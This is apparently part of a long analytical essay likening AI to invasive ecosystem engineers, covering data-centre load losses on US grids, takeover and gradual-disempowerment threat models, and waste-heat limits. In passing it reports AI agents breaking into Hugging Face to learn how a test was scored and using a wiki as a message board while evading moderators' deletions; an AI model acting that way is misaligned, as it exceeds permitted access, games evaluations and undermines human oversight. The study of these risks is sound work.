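The restrictions at curl, tldraw and Wikipedia would be fairly easy to reverse, but losing volunteers would be much harder to repair. A project can reopen to outside code in an afternoon, while a successor might need years to learn what a maintainer of twenty years knew. The figures from curl and Wikipedia measure the burden on volunteers, not how many have quit because of it. Maintainers were burning out long before AI could write bug reports, so any count of departures would need to be compared with earlier years.

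## How data centres change the power grids they join

AI affects the power grid through the data centres it runs in. Their operators buy electricity that other people also want, which raises prices. The data centres also change how the grid behaves, which can disturb the power supply even to people who have all the electricity they need.

The rise in electricity prices comes from ordinary competition for a resource. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026) estimates AI-related price rises in parts of this region. PJM also faces a growing shortage of generating capacity, and *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes its plans to buy more capacity and introduce new rules for cutting demand.

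More power stations would ease this problem, but they would not change how data centres react when something goes wrong on the grid, and that reaction is the ecosystem engineering. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) similarly distinguishes AI's direct use of resources from the harm that comes from building it into infrastructure.

### Why data centres leave the grid together

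A short circuit on a power line, which engineers call a fault, lowers the voltage nearby until automatic switches cut off the line, often in less than a tenth of a second. Lights may flicker, but most equipment keeps running. Computers are more sensitive to voltage drops, so data centres have backup supplies that take over at once.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes how data centres' backup supplies work. Many sites switch to batteries and return to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. Others use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these sites back by hand. Some sites also count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power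 until somebody reconnects them.

These settings make sense for each owner. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for Amazon's data centres, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to batteries costs the owner nothing, while a computer failure can be very expensive. But companies have copied designs from site to site, so thousands of devices react to the same dip in the same way.

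The grid then loses a large amount of demand almost instantly. Power stations are still producing enough for the earlier demand, and the surplus energy speeds up their generators. The generators turn in step, so the frequency of the grid's alternating current rises above the North American standard of 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). Voltage rises too, because grid operators use devices called capacitors to offset the voltage drop that heavy current causes along a line. When the current suddenly falls, the capacitors push the voltage too high. Large enough spikes can damage equipment or set off further disturbances.

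### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The line switched off and then reconnected automatically. Most lines do this because many faults are brief, such as when a branch touches a wire. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another dip in voltage.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
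|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnected |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end reconnected |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end reconnected |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | The first end tried again |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end tried again |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the six dips, which lasted only about a third of a second in total. The data centres disconnected themselves, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand. The grid's own protective equipment worked properly and did not disconnect any data centres.

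About 1,260 MW of this disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to sites that disconnected after counting three dips within a minute, because the line's attempts to reconnect had produced three in 16 seconds. The timings suggest that a small change could have prevented much of it. No ten-second period contained more than two dips, so a counter that covered ten seconds instead of a minute would not have reached three. The utility could also have spaced out the attempts to reconnect. According to Savalia, nobody had coordinated the line's protection scheme with that of the data centres.

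The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. Neither rise was large enough to endanger the grid. NERC was more concerned that planners had not prepared for so much demand to disappear suddenly, though they had long prepared for the sudden loss of power stations.

### A larger loss in 2026

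The same part of Virginia lost about 1,500 MW again in February 2025. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by MishTalk says this loss involved roughly 40 data centres, compared with about 70 in July 2024.

On 22 July 2026, PJM lost about 3,800 MW of demand, nearly 4% of its system's total. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. A wire had pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The grid's protective equipment again worked as designed.

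This event may have included a chain reaction. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, 2,970 MW of demand left the grid first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to leave. If so, some data centres stayed connected through the original fault and disconnected because others had. But the timings do not quite fit. Dominion puts the second wave at 7:57:40, while PJM's readings show that demand had already fallen by about 3,800 MW, more than the first wave's total, at 7:56:45.

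The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour. Instruments as far away as Illinois could detect the disturbance, and the data centres' backup power is polluting (Shaver, *Data Centers Are Already Stressing the Grid. Regulators Are Playing Catch-up*, 2026). There was no blackout, so the main harm to other users so far is a smaller margin of safety. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, nevertheless called this way of running the grid "unsustainable" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026).

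Future losses could be larger. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The July loss was about 38% of the present total. The same share of 40,000 MW would be about 15,000 MW, though the actual loss would probably be much smaller because voltage dips are local and many new sites will be far from any one fault. The size of a loss depends on how many sites are close together and share a design, as well as on their total demand.

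### Fast swings and distorted waves

Data centres can also disturb the grid when there is no fault. The thousands of chips training a large AI model calculate at full power in step and then pause to exchange results, so a site's demand can rise and fall within seconds. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) warns that oscillations can arise between several data centres, or between data centres and the grid. The main worry is resonance. Generators in different places naturally speed up and slow down slightly relative to one another, and a load that rises and falls at the same rate can enlarge that movement.

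Data centres can also distort the grid's voltage, which should rise and fall in a smooth wave. The power supplies in their computers and the motor drives in their cooling systems draw current unevenly, which adds faster waves, called harmonics, at multiples of 60 hertz. When this current flows through lines and transformers shared with other customers, it distorts the voltage those customers receive, and their appliances may run hotter and wear out sooner.

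Engineers summarise the problem as total harmonic distortion:

THD = √(V2² + V3² + V4² + …) / V1

Here V1 is the strength of the 60-hertz wave, V2 is the strength of the wave at twice that frequency, and so on. If the only two harmonics are 6% and 5% as strong as the 60-hertz wave, the total is √(0.06² + 0.05²), or about 7.8%. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) cautions that this figure alone cannot show whether equipment is at risk. Different harmonics can produce the same total, and only some of them may resonate with nearby equipment.

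### Is this happening in people's homes?

At the end of 2024, Bloomberg published an analysis of readings from about a million home sensors run by Whisker Labs. DatacenterDynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* reports that more than half of the homes with the worst power distortion were within 20 miles of significant data-centre activity. About 3.7 million people lived in the worst-affected areas. Bloomberg counted 10 MW or more as significant activity, according to *AI's Energy Hunger Is Straining America's Power Grids and Your Home Appliances*. Bloomberg treated an area as over the accepted limit if the worst readings from its sensors averaged at least 8% distortion.

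CleanTechnica reports that more than a third of the sensors around Chicago had high average readings for nine months, and that the local utility, ComEd, strongly questioned the analysis. ComEd also rejected a later claim by Whisker Labs that 40% of homes in one surveyed area had distorted power, calling Whisker Labs' measures unsubstantiated and not standard in the industry, according to Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*. heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that other companies said their own readings were within industry standards. *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse* includes Dominion's argument that most new data centres in Virginia need their own substation and transformer, which isolates them from circuits that serve homes.

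The readings are fairly good evidence that some homes receive distorted power, but weaker evidence that data centres cause it. Data centres and homes both cluster around cities, so the 20-mile figure means little without knowing what share of all homes are that close to a data centre. Energy Connects' *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* also mentions old equipment and extreme weather as strains on the grid. The usual engineering standard limits steady distortion at the point where a customer connects to the grid, so judging a home by its worst readings is a harsh test.

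The utilities' measurements are also inconclusive, because utilities rarely record distortion inside homes. A better study would measure distortion in the same homes before and after a data centre opened nearby, and compare them with similar homes further away. If data centres turn out to be responsible, the distortion may not be hard to correct. The energy consultant Carrie Bentley told Bloomberg, "If you know it exists, it is easy to fix."

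### From advice to enforceable rules

In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies a list of recommended practices, and their replies showed that most lacked adequate methods for dealing with computing loads. Their planning studies had not predicted the sudden losses, according to NERC (2026). On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its most serious level, which it had used only twice before in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

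NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions. Planners should collect each site's backup settings and how fast its demand can rise and fall, then study which faults could make many sites disconnect at the same time. Grid owners should install fault recorders and, where possible, test new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal. Companies had to report back but faced no penalty for not acting.

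On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But Wharton explains that this first set leaves out the most important requirement, that data centres "ride through" a fault by staying connected during brief dips. NERC expects to add it in 2027.

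Some grid operators are moving faster. A ride-through rule took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. According to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), the first sites built to it are about to open, although Cooper runs a company that supplies data centres. In November PJM asked FERC to approve a rule that would apply to new sites from January 2027 and give existing ones at least a year to comply. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event.

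PJM's rule and NERC's standards apply only to sites of at least 50 MW, whereas an earlier NERC draft started at 20 MW. This may leave a gap, because many sites just below 50 MW could together cause a large loss. If about 70 data centres shared the 1,500 MW loss in July 2024, they dropped an average of 21 MW each, and the average in February 2025 was about 38 MW. Some of those data centres, however, may be buildings on larger sites that the rules do cover.

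### How much of the invasion model applies

Data centres clearly change their neighbours' habitat, but most of the change lasts only while they are connected. In this they resemble autogenic engineers such as trees, whose shade disappears when they fall. The test used for websites, which asks what would remain if the traffic stopped, therefore separates habitat change from resource use less well here. If every data centre closed, the distortion they cause and the risk of sudden losses would disappear at once, yet neither is resource use. The trouble in Virginia, for example, came when data centres stopped taking electricity.

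Data centres mostly lack the feedback that helps zebra mussels spread. An unstable grid does not produce more data centres, and it probably deters their owners. Any feedback depends on human investment. For example, Dominion is building a new transmission line into Loudoun County, where many of Virginia's data centres are, partly to improve power quality. The extra capacity could attract more data centres. The no-benefit model therefore fits better, except that in it the first engineer does the most harm. A grid can easily absorb small losses of demand, but a large loss may cause disproportionate damage.

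These events are also weak evidence about AI in particular. NERC traced the 2024 loss to data centres without separating AI from other computing, and NERC (2026) has reviewed similar losses at cryptocurrency mines. The ecosystem engineers in these cases are the firms that choose the backup settings, regardless of what their computers are used for.

Firms can often change those settings without closing the data centre, which makes the effect more reversible than most biological invasions. PJM had similar trouble when wind and solar equipment disconnected during minor faults. It approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for that equipment in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. But adapting data centres may take longer than changing settings. Savalia warns that some existing equipment cannot ride through faults at all, and some necessary design changes will take years.

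## Whether an AI indifferent to people could make the Earth unfit for them

The damage that AI has done to websites, software projects and power grids is local, and people could undo most of it. Some researchers think that far more capable AI systems could make the whole Earth unlivable for people without being hostile to them. Put together, their accounts give an argument with four premises:

1. Some AI systems will have goals that leave out people's welfare and that more energy, materials and machinery would always help them pursue.
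2. These systems, or the automated industries they run, will grow large enough to change physical conditions across the planet.
3. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, while machines can work in a much wider one.
4. Nobody will keep conditions within the human range, because the AI systems have no reason to and people will be unable to make them.

### Goals with no stopping point

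The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the first premise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "infrastructure profusion". EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines this as turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, sacrificing humanity's long-term potential. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI converts the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was then unproved.

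An AI with a modest goal might still make the Earth unfit for people. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, there is still a small chance that it has miscounted. If it is 99.9% sure, building more sensors and computers might make it 99.99% sure. It has no other use for the materials, so checking again is always better than stopping.

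This reasoning applies to an AI that maximises its chance of success and gives no weight to the resources it uses. An AI that needed to be only 99% sure of success would stop after making its paperclips, and designers could also penalise side effects. But there is some evidence of real AI systems trying to make certain of success. By METR's account, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored, although they could already produce the flags.

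Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they believe that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such an AI did not care about people and used the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* reports that Yudkowsky also thinks an AI might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival. That would be a hostile act, so the comparison with ecosystem engineers does not cover it.

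### Conditions that people need and machines don't

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, come closest to putting the argument in ecological terms. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. They expect most such transformations to be fatal, because people need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, whereas machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars.

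Critch and Krueger concede that any particular route to disaster is unlikely, but point out that there are many. For example, if each of ten conditions had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because people who could still protect the air could probably protect the water too. The risk therefore depends less on the number of conditions than on whether people keep control.

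Critch and Krueger also compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be unlivable. This comparison seems too pessimistic, because the AI would start from a livable planet and people would have had some say in its goals. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how carefully people develop AI, but leave open how much care would be enough.

### An economy that no longer needs people

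The harm could come from many AI systems rather than one powerful one. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web" of automated companies. The scenario begins with software that helps managers run their firms. Firms that let the software make more decisions outcompete those that don't, until companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply one another without any human workers or customers.

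People are slow to object because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing once the companies stop using ordinary banks. Lawsuits under competition law fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen then gradually run out or become unusable.

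Critch tells several versions of the story. Either managers or engineers are automated first, and banks either fall behind or automate themselves. The versions all end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. Correcting or closing one company would therefore achieve little, much as removing a firm's agents achieves little while the firm profits from replacing them. Critch and Russell (2023) likewise argue in *TASRA* that even extinction need not result from a single misaligned system.

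In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), Critch estimates a 35% chance that people will go extinct after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He adds a further 50% for "industrial dehumanization", a gradual handover to an automated economy that kills people through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. In most of these cases, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These figures are personal judgements, not the output of a model. One reader replied that the post "doesn't really make a full case" for its plan of action, and another expected a flaw to appear once somebody worked out the details.

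Only part of this would be ecosystem engineering, as when a company changes people's habitat by poisoning water it has no use for. A company that uses up drinking water is competing with people for it, and Soares's phrase about using the world's resources also describes competition. The argument for catastrophe therefore does not depend on harm without competition, but it would be weaker if AI systems could be dangerous only by wanting what people have.

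### How people could lose the means to object

Critch's story requires people to become powerless while they are still well off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that might happen. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they cannot run without human participation. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages as customers, which gives firms a reason to please them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

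AI that did this work better and more cheaply would remove that leverage even if every system did what its owner asked. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can be less attentive to its citizens. People could still vote, but a government with automated police would have less to fear from ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs, either because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Losing those supply chains would be a loss of habitat without competition, as when a company closes its telephone line because most of its customers now use AI agents.

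Obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

This account of how people could lose control is plausible, but it probably overstates how much political power depends on being useful. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of influence in most democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live among their children, who are workers and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed people for some essential work, people would keep some of their leverage.

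### What the invasions support

Biological invasions are good evidence that harm does not require hostility. Cattle in New Mexico deprived woodpeckers of trees that the two species were not competing for, and carp uproot plants they are not trying to eat. In the no-benefit model, an ecosystem engineer can keep doing damage even if it gains nothing from it.

The invasions give weaker support to the premise about narrow conditions. Some residents lose nearly everything, like the mussels buried under mud in the Rhine. But in the marine studies, almost as many individual species benefited as were harmed, and few invasions seem to cause extinctions. However, ecologists have only studied invaders that change a lake or a forest. A species that loses one lake can often survive in another, but people would have nowhere else to go if the whole planet changed.

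The invasions cannot show that nobody could stop an AI. If anything, they suggest the opposite, since water plants came back in all four lakes from which researchers removed carp. But carp do not resist politically, run the economy or learn from failed attempts to remove them. Humans, unlike mussels and woodpeckers, can pass laws. The fourth premise therefore has to rest on evidence about AI and human institutions.

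### A worked example: waste heat

Heat is the easiest of the possible planetary changes to calculate. All machines give it off, and almost all the energy people use becomes heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). That is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have an effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate today.

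The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. This is because 1,360 watts reach each square metre facing the Sun, a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light, and the planet reflects about 30%:

1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre.

One per cent of that is 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1,200 TW in total. Energy use would have to grow 60-fold to reach it, which takes just under six doublings.

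A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it warms until the outgoing heat matches the incoming. If q is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight and T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (about 15 °C), Balbi and Lingam's formula becomes

warming = T₀ × ((1 + q)^(1/4) − 1).

With q = 0.01, the warming is 0.7 °C before feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. By the usual estimates, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C, including feedbacks. If the climate reacts to waste heat as it does to greenhouse gases, 2.4 watts per square metre would proportionally warm the planet by about 1.8 °C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.4 °C. This warming would take centuries to develop fully and would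 add to warming from other causes.

Two degrees of warming would be harmful but would not make the Earth unlivable. The next table applies the formula without feedbacks to the danger levels that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research. The last column uses 2% annual growth in energy use, their figure for the industrial-era average.

| Warming (no feedbacks) | What might happen | Share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2% growth |
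|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | About 2 °C once feedbacks are added | 1% | 60 | 210 |
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 8.6% | 520 | 320 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people | 18% | 1,060 | 350 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water | 72% | 4,300 | 420 |

Feedbacks would bring the later thresholds closer, though a simple proportion can't be relied on at such temperatures. Energy use would have to double about six times from today's level to reach the first row, and only about four more times to reach the third. By the time waste heat caused the first clear signs of warming, more than half of those doublings would already have happened.

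At 2% growth this is a problem for later centuries, but the argument about AI depends on automated industry growing much faster. If energy use doubled every year, the first row would be six years away and the third about ten. Yudkowsky is describing this sort of growth when he says that unchecked fusion plants and computing centres would mean "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense", as quoted in Briefly.

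The calculation assumes energy that would otherwise have stayed in fuel. Solar panels would add less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. They add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground or clouds would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, this cuts the extra heat to 30% of the energy collected, which would allow less than two more doublings of energy use for the same heating. Real panels would add more heat than that.

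Waste heat may not strictly count as ecosystem engineering, since Wright and Jones exclude the effects of an organism's own waste. But it would cause harm in the same way. The machines would gain nothing from warming the planet, and people would suffer even though no one had taken anything from them. Unlike the effect of carbon dioxide, the heating would stop if the machines did, although the oceans would take a long time to cool.

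### Would growth stop first?

One reply to the argument is that automated industry would run short of something before it made the Earth unlivable, because exponential growth cannot continue forever. In Critch's fastest story, each factory builds five more a day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, which is absurd. Opening mines, obtaining copper and cooling water, and preparing construction sites would all take time that the story largely leaves out.

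A limit on growth protects people only if it takes effect before conditions become dangerous to them. Balbi and Lingam's calculation gives no reason to expect that it would. Sunlight and nuclear fuel could supply far more than 1,200 TW, and the resulting heat would become dangerous to people long before the planet lost its water. Material limits are a good reason to doubt growth over days or months, but a weaker reason to doubt growth over decades.

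Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a species whose energy use grows exponentially. It can keep growing until it destroys itself, stop growing, or move its energy-intensive industry into space. An AI might choose the last of these for its own convenience, since space offers more sunlight and more room to get rid of heat. That would solve the problem of waste heat on Earth, but machines that collected most of the Sun's light could leave the planet in the dark.

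### Don't machines need stable conditions too?

Computers are in some ways more delicate than people. Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid because of voltage dips that would only have made a light flicker. Chips also need cooling, and making them takes very pure water and many specialised suppliers. An AI that depended on all this would have its own reasons to prevent wars, blackouts and extreme heat.

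An AI's interest in preserving the conditions its machines need would protect people only where people need the same conditions. A data centre in a world 12 °C warmer would cost more to cool but could probably still run, while people could not safely work outdoors across much of the tropics. Machines do not need farmland or breathable air, and oxygen corrodes them.

The better protection at present is that machines need people to mine their materials, build their factories and repair their power lines. Critch's story can only end badly once companies have automated all of that. This would require robots to do much of the physical work people do now, so progress in robotics is probably a better guide to this danger than progress in chatbots.

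### Would it be cheap to spare people?

The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. People who are optimistic about AI often argue that an AI able to build machines throughout the solar system would therefore give up almost nothing by leaving that light to humans. Yudkowsky responds directly to this argument.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18. That is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, and he would still say no. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that you could easily keep 41 stones in your house but probably don't. It adds that feeding eight billion people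 at 100 watts each would take 800 gigawatts, and that the AI would spare that much only if it preferred this to everything else it could do with the power.

The argument holds for an AI that is truly indifferent, because such an AI has no reason to spare people, however little it would give up by doing so. The argument is weaker if an AI might care slightly. The less an AI has to give up to spare people, the less it has to care, and at one part in 2.2 billion a very faint preference might be enough. *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the view that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, and that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Whether the first claim is true depends on how training shapes AI, which stories about billionaires and stones cannot settle. People do set aside land for animals they have no use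 for, though they also keep driving other species to extinction.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader version of this complaint. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a vague theory with parables and analogies instead of supporting it with evidence. The same complaint applies to arguing from beavers to AI without checking each step.

Timing is a bigger problem for the reply than indifference is. An AI that already had the solar system would give up little by sparing people, but any AI would start on Earth. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the oceans could serve as coolant for computers and that refusing to use up the Earth would slow the AI down. By the waste-heat figures, an AI that held its industry to 1,200 TW for people's sake would forgo the four further doublings that lead to the third row of the table, and with them more than nine-tenths of the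 energy it could have used on Earth by then. The sacrifice would become tiny only after it had moved most of its industry into space. Even then, solar collectors around the Sun would have to leave a gap that followed the Earth, and their infrared heat could cook the planet if the AI did not aim it elsewhere.

### Would people notice and stop it?

People would notice a 60-fold rise in energy use. In the comments on Critch's 2024 post, one reader argues that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder task would be agreeing that it was coming and on what to do about it. AI might help with both. According to Lawfare, one question Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

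A related view, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the argument from human frailty, is that AI is dangerous mainly when people are reckless, unwise or malicious with it. On this view, rules that restrain those people would also prevent the worst outcomes. This fits the events of 2026 fairly well, since OpenAI chose the weak safeguards and the owners of data centres chose the backup settings. It fits Critch's production web less well, because nobody in that story has to be reckless for the harm to happen, and each firm automates a little more to keep up with its rivals.

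Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects people to notice the harm only after they have come to depend on the system, when stopping it would mean giving up their own food and income. Meanwhile, companies would have the money to influence governments and public opinion. Schön and colleagues add that AI can spread faster than environmental rules can develop, and that many applications share a few underlying models, so a single fault can affect areas that used to be unconnected.

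Governments have contained some environmental threats but not others. In 1987, only two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer. A handful of companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. Governments have known about global warming for decades, but emissions kept rising, even where people could vote and protest, because nearly everyone relied on fossil fuels.

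By these standards, people could still restrain AI fairly easily in 2026. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, and most of the economy would survive without them. That would change if automated companies grew most people's food and supplied most of their power. Shutting them down would then be at least as hard as giving up oil.

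## Early signs that a habitat is being changed

To restrain a harmful system before they come to depend on it, people must notice early what it is doing. Ecologists have tried to spot harmful invaders early by studying the invader, the species around it and the habitat. None of their methods is reliable, though some are clearly better than others.

### Range, abundance and effect

Parker and colleagues' 1999 formula, I = R × A × E, estimates an invader's impact (I) by multiplying its range (R), abundance (A) and effect per individual (E). Suppose a burrowing species occupies 10 square kilometres, with 200 animals per square kilometre, and each animal digs up 5 square metres a year. That comes to 10,000 square metres a year, or 0.1% of the area. A second species with a tenth as many animals, each digging ten times as much, would dig up the same area but rank far lower in a survey that only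 counted animals.

The National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) lists several obstacles to using the formula for prediction, besides the difficulty of measuring E, the effect of each individual. Range and abundance are not independent, because species that occupy large areas also tend to be more common within them. Each individual's effect can change as the population grows. The formula also treats invaders one at a time, although they can help one another. For example, an introduced bird can spread the seeds of an introduced plant it feeds on.

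Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species*, used 1,258 studies to test whether damage rises in proportion to abundance. It roughly did for whole communities, where measures such as the number and diversity of native species fell by an average of 25% as invaders became more abundant. Single native populations fell by 20%, and they fell fastest while the invaders were still scarce. Invaders higher in the food web than the natives caused the steepest early losses and cut native populations by an average of 44%.

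A warning based on abundance would therefore often come after much of the damage was done. Similarly, in the no-benefit model of engineering, the first engineer removes more habitat than any later one. The comparison is loose, though, because these researchers grouped invaders by their place in the food web, and engineering does not work through feeding.

Fast spread is no better as a warning. Ricciardi and Cohen rated the harm done by 67 species from 0 to 7 and compared it with how fast each had spread (*The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact*, 2007). They found almost no correlation (−0.04). One species of Asiatic clam has hardly spread despite ample opportunity, yet it has had strong effects in San Francisco Bay. But the ratings covered only harm to native populations, not changes to physical habitat, so the result may not hold for ecosystem engineers.

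### Invaders unlike anything already there

A better clue is whether the habitat already has a similar species. Ricciardi and Atkinson (2004), in *Distinctiveness magnifies the impact of biological invaders in aquatic ecosystems*, examined invaders in seven bodies of water. They called an invader high-impact if there was evidence that it had helped cut a native species' population by more than 80%. They judged how unfamiliar each invader was by checking whether any native species belonged to the same genus, a group of closely related species that share the first part of their scientific name.

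In the North American Great Lakes, 16 of the 20 high-impact invaders belonged to genera that were new there, compared with 35 of the 115 others. The difference ran in the same direction in all seven places, but it was not statistically significant in three of them. Adding up all seven shows how useful the clue would be to somebody assessing a new arrival:

| Invader's genus | High-impact | Other | Share that was high-impact |
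|---|---|---|---|
| New to the place | 65 | 325 | 17% |
| Already there | 16 | 333 | 5% |

The study counts some species more than once because they invaded several places. An unfamiliar invader was between three and four times as likely as a familiar one to do severe damage, but five out of six unfamiliar invaders had no record of it. Some of those may not have been studied. The share that did severe damage would be smaller in most places, because the study left out any system where high-impact species made up less than 5% of the total.

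Zebra mussels suggest that an invader does more harm where native species have never lived with anything like it. They wiped out many populations of native mussels in North America, where no animal had attached itself to other mussels' shells in dense clusters. Such losses have been rare in Europe, where native mussels had lived alongside zebra mussels in the distant past. But Ricciardi and Atkinson admit that nobody can tell which trait missing from a habitat will matter until an invader with that trait arrives.

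An invader's record elsewhere can help people recognize early signs that it is changing a habitat. In *Predicting the impacts of an introduced species from its invasion history*, Ricciardi calls that record a valuable guide and applies it to zebra mussels. A new AI model has no such record. Its predecessors do, but an update can make the new model behave differently from them.

AI systems don't belong to genera either. A rough substitute would be to ask whether anything was already doing the same thing to the same system at a similar rate. Crawlers had been visiting websites since the 1990s, and site operators had at least some customs for dealing with them. But DseWiki, the German-language site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, had never had thousands of edits in a week from contributors who made backups when a moderator deleted their pages.

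### Damage that standard assessments leave out

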